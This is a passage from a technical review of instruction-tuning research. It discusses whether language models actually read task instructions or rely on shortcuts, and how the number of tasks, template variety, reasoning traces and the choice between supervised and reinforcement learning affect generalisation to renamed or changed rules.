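| All but the meanings of labels | 89% | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| All but the labels and their meanings | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 |
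| All the words, in random order | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Nothing | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Deleting the text about labels, which makes up a fifth of the total, lowered the larger model's score by 9.8 points, slightly more than deleting the whole definition did. Deleting the secondary details, which make up 44%, lowered it by only 1.5 points.

Yin and colleagues also replaced the definitions with a form listing the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels. The larger model scored 53.2 with this form, almost the same as with full definitions. Wang and colleagues' models had done very badly when given only the dataset and category names, but those prompts contained neither labels nor worked examples.

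These results fit Kung and Peng's view that models mostly learn the form of the answer, but some details suggest otherwise. Yin and colleagues split the classification tasks by whether their labels had appeared in training. Deleting the list of labels lowered performance by 15.9 points when the labels were new, but did not lower it when they were familiar. For familiar labels, deleting their meanings lowered performance by 13.2 points. A label like "yes" means something different in each task, and the model apparently used the definition to find out what, which is a modest form of reading. Word order also mattered, since shuffled definitions gave the larger model less than half the benefit of intact ones.

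Size probably explains part of the disagreement. Deleting the meanings of labels lowered the larger model's score by 6.4 points, but lowered the score of the 770-million-parameter model, the size Kung and Peng mainly used, by only 0.7. But they also found a small loss in a LLaMA model that is larger still, so size can't be the whole explanation.

A more basic problem with both sets of results is that the models always had one or two worked examples in the prompt when Kung and Peng or Yin and colleagues damaged the definitions. Those examples are part of $x$. If two solved cases already show that the task is to write a title, $\Delta$ is close to zero for the definition, and removing the definition should make little difference even to a careful reader. Wang and colleagues' definitions also added much less once examples were present. The experiments therefore show that models can do without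 most of a definition when they have examples, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when someone types only an instruction.

Kung and Peng got a contrasting result with Alpaca, which had trained on a wide variety of instructions and which they tested without further training. Replacing full definitions with simplified ones lowered its score on open-ended tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even with an example in the prompt. A model trained on different data can evidently make more use of a definition.

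Yin and colleagues then tried deleting phrases from the task definitions at test time, without retraining. For each task, they removed a phrase whenever this didn't lower the score on 100 examples. For the larger model, 41% of the text remained, and the score on fresh examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The remaining text was often ungrammatical and sometimes lacked a main verb. The prompts also included solved examples below the definition, which makes the result less surprising.

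Yin and colleagues were puzzled that deleting label information from the definitions, which only classification tasks have, also lowered the larger model's score on open-ended tasks. The score fell from 41.2 to 35.5, about the same as with no definitions at all. The shortcut may explain this. If the definitions of classification tasks stop being useful, training does less to reinforce the use of definitions in general, and the model may come to rely on the examples for every task. Nobody has tested this explanation.

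### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

A more direct test is to change the instruction so that the right answer also changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model has no reference answer to copy.

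Their card game gives the model four cards and asks for a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Under the rules in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It turns by compass direction in training ("north", "southwest") and relative to its heading in the test ("left", "slightly right"). Each task has one version in text and another with images.

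Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial supervised training and then continued with one method or the other. This table shows scores under the changed rules, as the percentage of games solved or of correct navigation steps:

| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
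| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The most striking result is from navigation in text. The model already followed the unfamiliar turning rules 80.8% of the time, but further supervised training on compass directions almost eliminated that ability.

The card results are harder to interpret. The differences are only a few points, and the new rule also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never came up in training, so a model could read the rule correctly and still fail. The example test prompt that Chu and colleagues print also contradicts itself, giving the values 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but 10 in the description of the output. This may be only a slip in the illustration.

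They argue that the fault lies in supervised fine-tuning itself and not in the data, because performance under the new rule still fell when they trained on more varied material that included mistakes and corrections. But all of that material used the same rule for face cards, so the model never had to read the instructions to find out what a king was worth.

### Sokoban with renamed moves

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the unchanging prompt was the cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves boxes around a grid onto marked squares and can push them but not pull them.

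They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions from small grids with a single box. The reference answer for each position was the next move in a solution, and the moves were always called up, down, left and right. They then tested the models on puzzles of the same difficulty with three sets of new names for the moves. One set used the numbers 1 to 4, another used the letters A to D, and the last was an arbitrary mixture where * meant up, & meant down, 1 meant left and M meant right. Each prompt explained the names.

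Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with any of the new ones. These scores alone don't show why it failed. The model might have ignored the new names, or they might have left it unable to solve the puzzle.

To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment. Its prompt tells the model to answer with numbers, but the program running the puzzle accepts only the old names (up, down, left and right), so a model can succeed only by ignoring that instruction. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it was still choosing good moves and using the old names for them.

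To fix this, they drew four random words for each training example and told the model which move each word stood for. The correct move still depended only on the grid, but the word for it now depended on the prompt. A model that saw the four words but ignored their meanings could only guess among them, for an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, per example. When the names were fixed, a model could ignore the definitions without increasing its loss.

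These are Qwen's success rates after each kind of training:

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixture | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Answers only, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Reasoning traces, fixed names | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning traces, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
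| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |

After training on varied names, Qwen did nearly as well under the new names as under the original ones, and its success rate in the fake environment fell to zero. Llama's success rate likewise rose from zero to between 0.85 and 0.91 under all three renamings, and fell from 0.90 to zero in the fake environment. This is the best causal evidence for the shortcut in language models, because the training method stayed the same and changing the data had the effect the theory predicts.

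With varied names and no reasoning traces, Qwen's success rate fell from 0.64 to 0.53 on larger grids and from 0.19 to 0.09 on larger grids with two boxes.

### Fine-tuning can remove an ability the model already had

Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models gave a permitted answer, such as a number from 1 to 4, whether or not it was the right move. With the new names, this share started high and fell quickly during training. The models could follow instructions with the new names before they had learned much Sokoban, and they lost that ability as they learned the game.

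This fits with evidence that pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed. Another language model compared this model's answers to new instructions with those of a version trained with the instructions included, and chose the former 43.3% of the time. In the same comparison, it chose the untuned model's answers 2.4% of the time. Training on responses alone can't teach which response belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. Even before tuning, it gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction about 80% of the time.

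Training on one narrow task also brought this ability out. A model trained only to write poems from titles could write other things on request, and was preferred to the normally trained version 22.9% of the time. A model trained only on chess games showed no such improvement.

Results were similar for Llama-2 and for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. So a model doesn't have to learn to read instructions from instruction tuning. It may matter more whether tuning preserves what the model could already do. Tuning mostly did so in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, which used light training on about a thousand responses, but not in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 15 passes over thousands of examples with the same names for the moves.

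If fine-tuning overwrites an existing ability, keeping the model close to its original state should protect it. Lin and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L' = L + \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\theta_0$ for their values before fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and fixed names, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of the renamed puzzles, compared with none without the penalty. The penalty thus preserved some of the model's ability to follow instructions, but it also made the model worse at the task it was learning, as success with the original names fell from 92% to 77%.

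Reinforcement learning may preserve it in a similar way. Chu and colleagues also used a single rule in reinforcement learning, so a model that ignored the rule could have earned full reward. This shortcut was just as available as in supervised training, and the derivation can't explain why the model didn't take it. One possibility is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives and so changes it less. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, though only for a very simple classifier: supervised training also fits the style of the reference answers, which can disturb earlier knowledge even if every answer is correct. But when supervised training had already reduced a model's score on the changed navigation rules to below 1%, Chu and colleagues found that subsequent reinforcement learning did not restore it.

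### What reasoning traces add

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, reasoning traces, which are written-out steps that lead to the answer, helped with renamed moves even when the names in training never varied. They raised Qwen's score from zero to between 0.22 and 0.80. Llama gained less, reaching between 0.21 and 0.43, and still solved 32% of puzzles in the fake environment. For both models, traces combined with varied names worked best.

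Reinforcement learning is usually the more robust method in such comparisons, but here much of its advantage may come from the reasoning. Lin and colleagues started it from a model that already had some training on traces, so the fair comparison is with supervised training on traces and fixed names. Qwen averages 0.67 across the three renamings after reinforcement learning and 0.58 after supervised training on traces. Llama does worse after reinforcement learning, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.32, but its reinforcement learning went badly in general and reached only 0.43 with the original names.

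The supervised models trained on traces also relied indirectly on reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on each task by reinforcement learning, then used it to generate the traces and kept only those that led to correct answers. The result for varied names without traces doesn't have this complication.

Traces matter more in the card game. These are Qwen's success rates with different values for the face cards:

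| Training | All 10, as in training | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed values | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Answers only, varied values | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning traces, fixed values | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning traces, varied values | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The last column shows scores on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested. Lin and colleagues write that varying the prompts effectively resolves the failures Chu and colleagues had reported, but without traces, varying the prompts raised this score only from 0.06 to 0.07. The remaining difficulty is probably arithmetic, since Qwen did about as badly when the cards had numbers from 14 to 19. With traces, the score was 0.86 even though the values never changed in training. Perhaps writing out the value of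 each card before calculating makes the model look up the rule.

Qwen's result with fixed values and no traces also doesn't fit the explanation very well. It solved only 1% of games in the fake version, so it was not simply applying the old rule. Llama fits much better. It solved 71% of games under the training rule, none when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake version.

Lin and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by averaging scores over the test conditions, including the renamed ones, so the best scores are probably slightly too high. They also tested only two tasks and two models. Neither limitation casts doubt on a difference as large as 0 versus 0.92.

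A more serious limit is that training varied the same thing as the test. The model practised looking up the names of four moves in a prompt that was otherwise the same, and the test gave it four more names to look up. In the card game the overlap was even closer, since one of the training rules already made a jack worth 7. The experiment shows that a model will learn to read a particular part of the prompt if the answer depends on it, but not that the same model would cope if the whole explanation were rewritten, moved or cut to three words. The theory gives no reason to expect that it would. If the layout never changes in training, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by learning to look in one place for one kind of information.

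## Does training on more tasks solve the problem?

Training on more tasks makes a model better at new ones, as long as the new instructions look like the training instructions. This is one of the best-supported results about instruction tuning. In their survey, Lou and colleagues say that performance depends most on the range of training tasks and the scale of the model. But most of the experiments behind this result used test instructions in formats that also appeared in training, so they are weak evidence about what happens when the format changes.

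"More data" can also mean more tasks, more examples per task, or more instructions per task. A training set of 100,000 examples could contain 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each or 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each, and each task could come with one instruction or ten. Task breadth is only the number and variety of tasks. When Lin and colleagues gave new names to the moves in Sokoban, they varied the instructions and kept the task the same.

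Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Flan Collection* that published task counts are only estimates because each collection defines a task in its own way. In SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, for example, removing duplicates from a list of numbers and removing multiples of 3 are separate tasks. In FLAN, a dataset counts once, even if some of its templates reverse the task.

### Scaling results from 2022 and 2023

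Wang and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and examples per task separately. The score on unseen tasks grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to 757, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help. At 64 examples each, 757 tasks require about 48,000 examples, or 1% of the five million in the whole collection.

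Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 scored by a model with three billion parameters trained on 128 tasks.

Longpre and colleagues extended this to 1,836 tasks and five sizes of T5. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, scores again grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. On tasks that were part of the training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined slightly, with smaller declines for larger models.

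Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, asked how new a new task can be. They combined eight collections and trained OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters, on between 16 and 1,531 tasks. Some test tasks belonged to categories that were absent from training, such as grammar correction. Others were new tasks from a category the model had practised, such as another question-answering dataset. All the models trained for 2,000 steps, so more tasks meant less practice on each. These are average scores without examples in the prompt, in a mixture of ROUGE-L and accuracy:

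| Training tasks | New categories | New tasks in known categories | Tasks from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

Training on more tasks raised the scores in the first two columns by 20 and 22 points, so it helped about as much with unfamiliar categories as with familiar ones. Scores on the training tasks hardly changed.

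The last step, from 1,024 to 1,531 tasks, is much smaller than the others, at little more than half a doubling. For a step that size, the earlier trend predicts gains of about two points in each of the first two columns, but the actual gains were 1.0 and 0.2. This suggests that the gains flatten somewhat after 1,024 tasks, though differences this small could easily be noise.

### What the extra tasks teach

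Some of this growth probably comes from learning what form an answer should take rather than learning to read instructions. With 16 training tasks, Iyer and colleagues' model scored 10.8 on detecting toxic language. The answer is one of a few fixed labels, so a score that low suggests that the model mostly wrote something else. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 56.4. Training on 1,531 tasks raised it from 10.8 to 61.6 without examples, so in this category the five examples produced most of the improvement that came from about 1,500 extra tasks.

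The same overlap appears across the ten categories that Iyer and colleagues tested both with and without examples in the prompt. Increasing the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,531 added 19.4 points without examples and 9.2 points with five, so the benefit was about half as large when the prompt showed what an answer looks like. This fits Kung and Peng's finding that training on one example per task was enough to make a model choose permitted labels.

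The variety of the tasks made little difference in this experiment. Training on the 673 tasks in the four largest categories gave an average score of 42.2. Interpolating between the results for 256 and 1,024 randomly chosen tasks gives an estimate of about 42.4 for 673 tasks drawn from the whole collection. The categories are very broad, however, and one that covers all of question answering already contains plenty of variety.

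More varied training data can also lower performance. When Iyer and colleagues made ordinary dialogues 0.5% of the training data, the average score on prompts without examples fell from 46.0 to 44.8. The model followed answer formats less reliably, so the loss was mainly on tasks that require a single word or a short piece of text in a fixed form. On word analogies, for instance, the score fell from 17.2 to 10.4.

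### Rewriting strings

Natural tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to vary only their number. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem with an artificial task in which the instruction is a rule for replacing letters. The model receives a rule and a string, and has to replace the leftmost match in the string.

The 2025 follow-up, *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025), gives the example of applying the rule aa → bac to the string caaba. Replacing "aa" with "bac" leaves the "c" before it and the "ba" after it, so the answer is cbacba. The string cabab contains no "aa", so it should be returned unchanged. The task is trivial for a person, but chains of such rules can carry out any computation.

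Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on one million examples, divided evenly among a number of rules that varied from model to model, and tested them on rules they had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. The results changed abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to apply new ones, even when each training rule appeared in only a handful of examples.

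A random string doesn't reveal which rule applies, so a model couldn't ignore the rule. But it could still treat each rule as a label and memorise what to do for it. With 200 rules, that means learning 200 separate replacements, with plenty of examples for each. As the number of rules grows, memorising them all gets harder while the general procedure stays the same. This plausibly explains the abrupt change, though it wasn't confirmed by looking inside the models.

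A model trained on few rules could still look competent on a poorly chosen test. When some of the rules didn't apply to their strings, these models returned every string unchanged, which is correct only when the rule doesn't apply. If half of the test were such cases, the models would get half of it right without ever applying a rule.

Nor is 400 a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the letters to be replaced occurred in the training strings, and tested with anywhere from 1 to 20 occurrences. These are the shares of correct answers:

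| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Always 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Always 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Models trained on 500 rules with varied strings did about as well as models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 rules with some of the uniform sets. So varied inputs can make up for some missing variety in the instructions, but they didn't help at all when there were only 200 rules.

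A model needs training on more rules when the examples are spread unevenly among them. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply when a few rules took up most of the examples, presumably because the rare ones had little effect on training. With 10,000 rules, the same unevenness lowered accuracy only slightly. This is reassuring for real collections, where a few kinds of task usually dominate.

Pretraining seems to lower the requirement a great deal. In the follow-up, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). To apply this one to (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognise that a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, accuracy on unseen rules rose from 44% with 10 rules to 80% with 40. For more deeply nested expressions, it rose from 33% to 58%. Even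 after training on only ten rules, the model could apply some new ones. We can therefore infer very little from the figure of 400 about how many natural-language tasks a pretrained model needs.

### Many rules of one kind

Training on many rules was not enough when the rules were too similar. Zhang and colleagues trained models on rules whose strings followed a strict pattern. One set repeated each letter (aaabbbccc), another repeated a block (abcabc), and a third mirrored a block (abccbaabc). They then tested the models on strings with fewer repetitions.

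Models trained on a single pattern could apply new rules with the same amount of repetition, but their accuracy on less repetitive rules was always zero. Training on both repeated letters and repeated blocks didn't help. Only models trained on all three patterns could apply less restricted rules, and they needed more than 500 training rules. This is stronger evidence that variety helps than Iyer and colleagues' comparison of categories, because the rules differed only in pattern.

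The follow-up found something similar with real data. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics and coding problems, then replaced half of the data with one of two general collections. One was OpenOrca, which contains reasoning that GPT models wrote for FLAN tasks, and the other was the data behind Alpaca. The third column gives scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following with over 500 prompts, and the last gives the average over all their tests:

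| Training data | Examples | IFEval | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 20,000 | 25.3 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 80,000 | 24.7 | 41.7 |
| Half mathematics and code, half Alpaca data | 20,000 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Half mathematics and code, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 | 44.9 |

Training on four times as much of the same data did not improve instruction following, whereas replacing half of it with general collections raised the score by 11 to 19 points. However, the new data differed in style as well as in subject. The general collections contain ordinary requests, which are probably much closer to the prompts in IFEval than mathematics problems are. It is therefore unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from variety and how much from a more familiar format.

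In a similar experiment, a coding model trained on 20,000 examples, including 2,000 general instructions, averaged 67.1 on coding tests, compared with 66.4 when trained on 75,000 examples of code alone. The difference is small, and 67.1 was the best result from five mixtures of 20,000 examples. Replacing more of the code with general instructions eventually lowered the score.

### Instructions that stay hard

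In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) looked at which new instructions a model still gets wrong after training on many others. Each instruction was a regular expression, a pattern that a string either matches or doesn't. For example, the pattern a\*b means any number of a's followed by one b, so "aab" matches and "aaa" does not.

Researchers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 1,000 patterns with 20 strings each, the best split they found for 20,000 training examples. On 500 new patterns, the model classified 97.1% of strings correctly on average, but it classified every test string correctly for only 69.9% of the patterns. For about one pattern in ten, it was less than 90% accurate.

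The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of pattern. This table shows the percentage of patterns on which the model was at least 90% accurate:

| Property of the pattern | Patterns without it | Patterns with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not "star-free", which often means it requires counting in cycles, such as odd or even | 91.9 | 71.9 |
| Matches more than 64 short strings | 95.1 | 57.5 |

Patterns that combined many operations were also harder, although the effect was smaller. So were strings that required the model to keep track of more of what came before. Among patterns with the same number of operations, those with parts that had never appeared in training were no harder than the others. The model could evidently combine familiar symbols in new ways, but some of the resulting instructions were too difficult for it to carry out.

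Finlayson and colleagues suggest that less precise instructions may be harder in general, since patterns that match many strings were the hardest. This extends only loosely to an underspecified request like "Summarise". Even a pattern that matches thousands of strings gives exactly one right answer for each string, so a model that fails on it has all the information it needs.

Finlayson and colleagues then built a second collection of 1,000 patterns with the difficult properties and tested each model on both collections:

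| Trained on | Tested on ordinary patterns | Tested on hard patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patterns | 89.6 | 23.4 |
| Hard patterns | 11.0 | 65.6 |

The lower left figure is the most surprising. The model trained on hard patterns did very badly on ordinary ones, even though these use the same symbols and operations and are easier for a model trained on them. Both models trained on 1,000 instructions, so the number of instructions can't explain the difference. As with the repetitive strings, training on a narrow range of instructions mostly helped only within that range.

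The model dates from 2022, so current models may find these particular patterns easy.

### Variety and quantity since 2025

In most recent studies, new kinds of data help more than additional data of the same kind. *DIVE* (2026) tested this with models that use tools such as web search. One set of models trained on 12,000 examples, with tools from one to four domains. A second set trained on 12,000 to 48,000 examples of a single kind of research task, always with the same tools. The models with more varied tools did better on unfamiliar tests, even with a quarter of the data. More data of the same kind mainly improved performance on familiar tasks.

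The evidence is weaker in *Forge* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on optimisation problems. Training on ten tasks gave a score of 53.6 on tests outside the training data, compared with 53.0 for training on three tasks with the same total amount of data. This 0.6-point difference is very small, though *Forge* calls it a striking finding. Training in several stages instead of one changed the same score by 0.2.

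*InternBootcamp* (2025) found a much clearer benefit. Scores rose almost linearly as the number of reinforcement learning tasks grew from 8 to 512, and the model could learn some tasks only when it trained on others at the same time. However, this benefit concerns learning the training tasks. The evaluation set also comes from the same project, so it doesn't test unfamiliar formats.

If variety is what matters, developers need a way to measure it. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared measures of variety by fine-tuning models on 53 datasets. A new measure, which combines the differences between examples with how much information they carry, tracked the models' performance much better than earlier measures did. The number of tasks is probably a poor measure of variety because, as the string and pattern experiments suggest, a thousand tasks can be nearly alike.

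Variety is also harder to collect than quantity. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn ordinary documents into about 1.08 billion instructions, using 4.3 million templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. The number of distinct templates $y$ that $x$ documents make use of is roughly

$$y = 16{,}891 \, x^{0.24}$$

Doubling the number of documents therefore adds only about 18% more templates, so it takes about 18 times as many documents to double the number of templates. If each new template helped as much as a new task did in the older experiments, further gains from breadth would require a very large number of additional documents.

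### Breadth within one format

How we interpret the older scaling results depends on which formats the test instructions came in. Wang and colleagues tested within a single format, while Iyer and colleagues tested on several, most of which were also in the training data. In their experiment, a larger random sample of tasks would also tend to cover more formats, so some of the gain from training on more tasks may have come from the variety of formats.

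Longpre and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter T5 on different collections, which allows a comparison across styles. These are accuracies on MMLU:

| Collection | Tasks | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| All of P3 | a few hundred at most | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS | about 1,600 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan 2022, which combines these and others | 1,836 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

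SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS has about 25 times as many tasks as FLAN, yet the model trained on it did worse, so the number of tasks did not decide the ranking of the first three. Format may be one reason, since SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS has only one instruction per task, written as a long definition. But the collections also differ in what their tasks are about, and many of the 1,600 tasks in SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS resemble one another.

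Even Flan 2022 owes its success only partly to its number of datasets. The researchers also added reversed tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer. Removing these lowered the score on prompts without examples from 50.3 to 41.7, about the same as the original FLAN's.

Two of Iyer and colleagues' results concern format more directly. When they increased FLAN's share of the training data from 5% to between 20% and 35%, accuracy on an unseen cause-and-effect task in FLAN's format rose from 79.2% to between 81.2% and 91.2%. The shares of the other collections also changed, but the model did better on this task with all nine new mixtures.

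Iyer and colleagues also retested Wang and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model, whose training prompts always included two worked examples. It scored 65.3 with two examples, 46.1 with none and 58.4 with five. Missing information partly explains the drop with no examples, but it can't explain the drop with five. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the model is heavily biased towards the number of examples it was trained with. Their own 175-billion-parameter model, trained on a mixture of formats, stayed between 51.5 and 53.6. Their conclusion may be too strong, because Wang and colleagues' smaller model did no worse when given four examples instead of two. Longer prompts or some other detail of the retest could have caused part of the drop with five examples.

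The string experiments have the same limitation to a greater degree, because every rule was given to the model in the same format: the letters to find, the letters to insert, and the string. A model that had learned 100,000 rules in this format might still fail on the instruction "swap the first aa for bac", because nothing in its training required it to understand a sentence like that.

Training on more tasks in the same layout wouldn't teach a model to read other layouts, because a model that can read only that layout already reaches the lowest possible training loss. Gu and colleagues' model failed on short prompts even after training on well over a thousand tasks, which fits this explanation. More tasks help when a new task comes with the kind of instruction the model has practised reading, but they don't prepare it for a kind of instruction that was missing from all of its training tasks.

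## Which changes to the training instructions help?

If adding tasks doesn't prepare a model for a new kind of instruction, developers can try varying the instructions instead. They can word each task in several ways without changing the answer, which should make the model depend less on any one wording. They can also pair one input with instructions that call for different answers, so that the model can't find the right answer from the input alone. Both changes can improve scores, but it is much less clear that either prepares a model for a new kind of instruction, because few experiments test that.

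### More templates and mixed formats

The oldest remedy is to write several prompt templates for each dataset. Sanh, Webson and colleagues tested this by keeping T0's training datasets fixed and changing the number of prompts per dataset. One version had one prompt per dataset, another averaged 5.7, and the full T0 averaged 8.03. More prompts gave better and more consistent results on held-out tasks. Going from 5.7 to 8.03 prompts raised the median score across prompts on 9 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8.

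The prompts added in that last step asked for something other than the dataset's original task, so the same inputs came with different tasks and answers. These new tasks may have contributed as much to the gain as the larger number of prompts did. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the test covered only one style of prompt.

Longpre and colleagues also varied the format when they built Flan 2022, mixing training prompts that contain demonstrations with prompts that don't. They found that this improved results on both kinds of prompt by two points or more. By contrast, the model that Iyer and colleagues retested had always been trained with two demonstrations, and it did much worse with none.

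Mixing formats works by removing the mismatch between training and use. Both formats in the test were also in training, so the result doesn't show that a model can handle a format it wasn't trained on.

### One template or several

Sadrieh (2026) made a much more detailed comparison in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, training four models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others, which cover kinds of task absent from training. The models were Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, none of which had already been instruction-tuned.

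Suppose dataset $i$ has examples numbered $j$ and templates numbered $l$. Template $l$ turns example $j$ into a prompt $x_{i,j,l}$ with the expected answer $y_{i,j,l}$. Single-template instruction fine-tuning (SIFT) uses one template per dataset, and multi-template instruction fine-tuning (MIFT) uses a chosen set $\mathcal{S}_i$ of them:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{SIFT}} = \{(x_{i,j,1},\, y_{i,j,1})\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{MIFT}}(\mathcal{S}) = \{(x_{i,j,l},\, y_{i,j,l}) : l \in \mathcal{S}_i\}$$

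In most runs, $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the largest group of templates whose expected answers match on every example, and it contains 5.3 templates on average. The instruction therefore varies while the answer stays the same.

This table gives average ROUGE-L scores. The figures for one template are averages of three runs, each with a different template. The figures for several templates come from training on all of them in random order. "Known tasks" means new examples from the training datasets, presented with the training templates.

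| Model | New tasks, one template | New tasks, several | Known tasks, one template | Known tasks, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 48.2 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.4 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

Training on several templates helped all four models. The gain was between 8 and 13 points on known tasks, where the model had practised every template in the test, but only 2 to 6 points on new tasks with new templates. In three of the four models, the gain on new tasks was about a third of the gain on known tasks. This fraction is only a rough guide because the two tests contain different tasks. Sadrieh also advises caution with Qwen3-8B, where the training left the output layer unchanged.

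The new templates come from PromptSource, like the training templates, so this tests new tasks and new wordings in a familiar style.

Longer training could explain part of the gain on new tasks. Each run went through the examples once per template, so a model with five templates took about five times as many training steps as a model with one. Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in early trials, but the main comparison doesn't hold the number of steps fixed.

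The other is the form of the answer. When the models only had to rank the permitted answers by probability, the gain on new tasks fell to 1.1 points for the smaller Llama and to less than half a point for both Qwen models. The larger Llama gained 2.8 points. Sadrieh attributes the small differences to a ceiling, but these accuracies are mostly around 50%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. It seems more likely that using several templates mainly improved what the models wrote, although the outputs Sadrieh checked by hand did have the right form.

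The number of templates matters most at the start. Sadrieh varied it for the two small models:

| Templates per dataset | Llama3.2-1B, new tasks | Llama3.2-1B, known tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, new tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 66.1 | 53.2 | 65.9 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 67.8 | 53.8 | 67.7 |
| 5.3 on average | 52.2 | 70.5 | 54.8 | 69.8 |
| 6.3 on average | 54.1 | 69.9 | 54.9 | 70.2 |

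Choosing the template that had worked best in each dataset did not help Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh trained new models on either the best or the worst template from each dataset, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.1 on new tasks after training on the worst templates, compared with 53.2 after training on the best.

### Steadier answers to the same question

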